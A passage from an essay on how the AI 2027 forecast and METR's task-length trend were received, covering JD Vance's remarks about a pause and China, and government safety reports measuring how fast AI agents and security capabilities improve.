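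A defender of the title replied that the alternatives would have attracted less attention. That may be true, and it is an argument about persuasion. Anyone who read only the title would have missed the later dates in the supplement.

### Readers in government

In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, which had come out weeks before. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Three months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had said that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The forecast got his attention, but he did not say whether it had changed his expected date for advanced AI or his estimate of the danger. His worry about China is also central to the scenario's story, so he could have picked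 it up there without opening the timeline model.

Officials have used time horizons in a more technical way. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which an international panel under Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, used METR's trend to describe how quickly AI agents were improving. The UK government's AI Security Institute applied the same kind of measure to computer security in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, estimating that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months.

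The institute did more than repeat METR's number. Its staff could test models themselves, so they could have found out if AI had not been improving at such tasks. Their result is further evidence that AI was improving quickly, and it gives ministers a better reason to take the trend seriously than METR's graph alone. It does not show when AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job.
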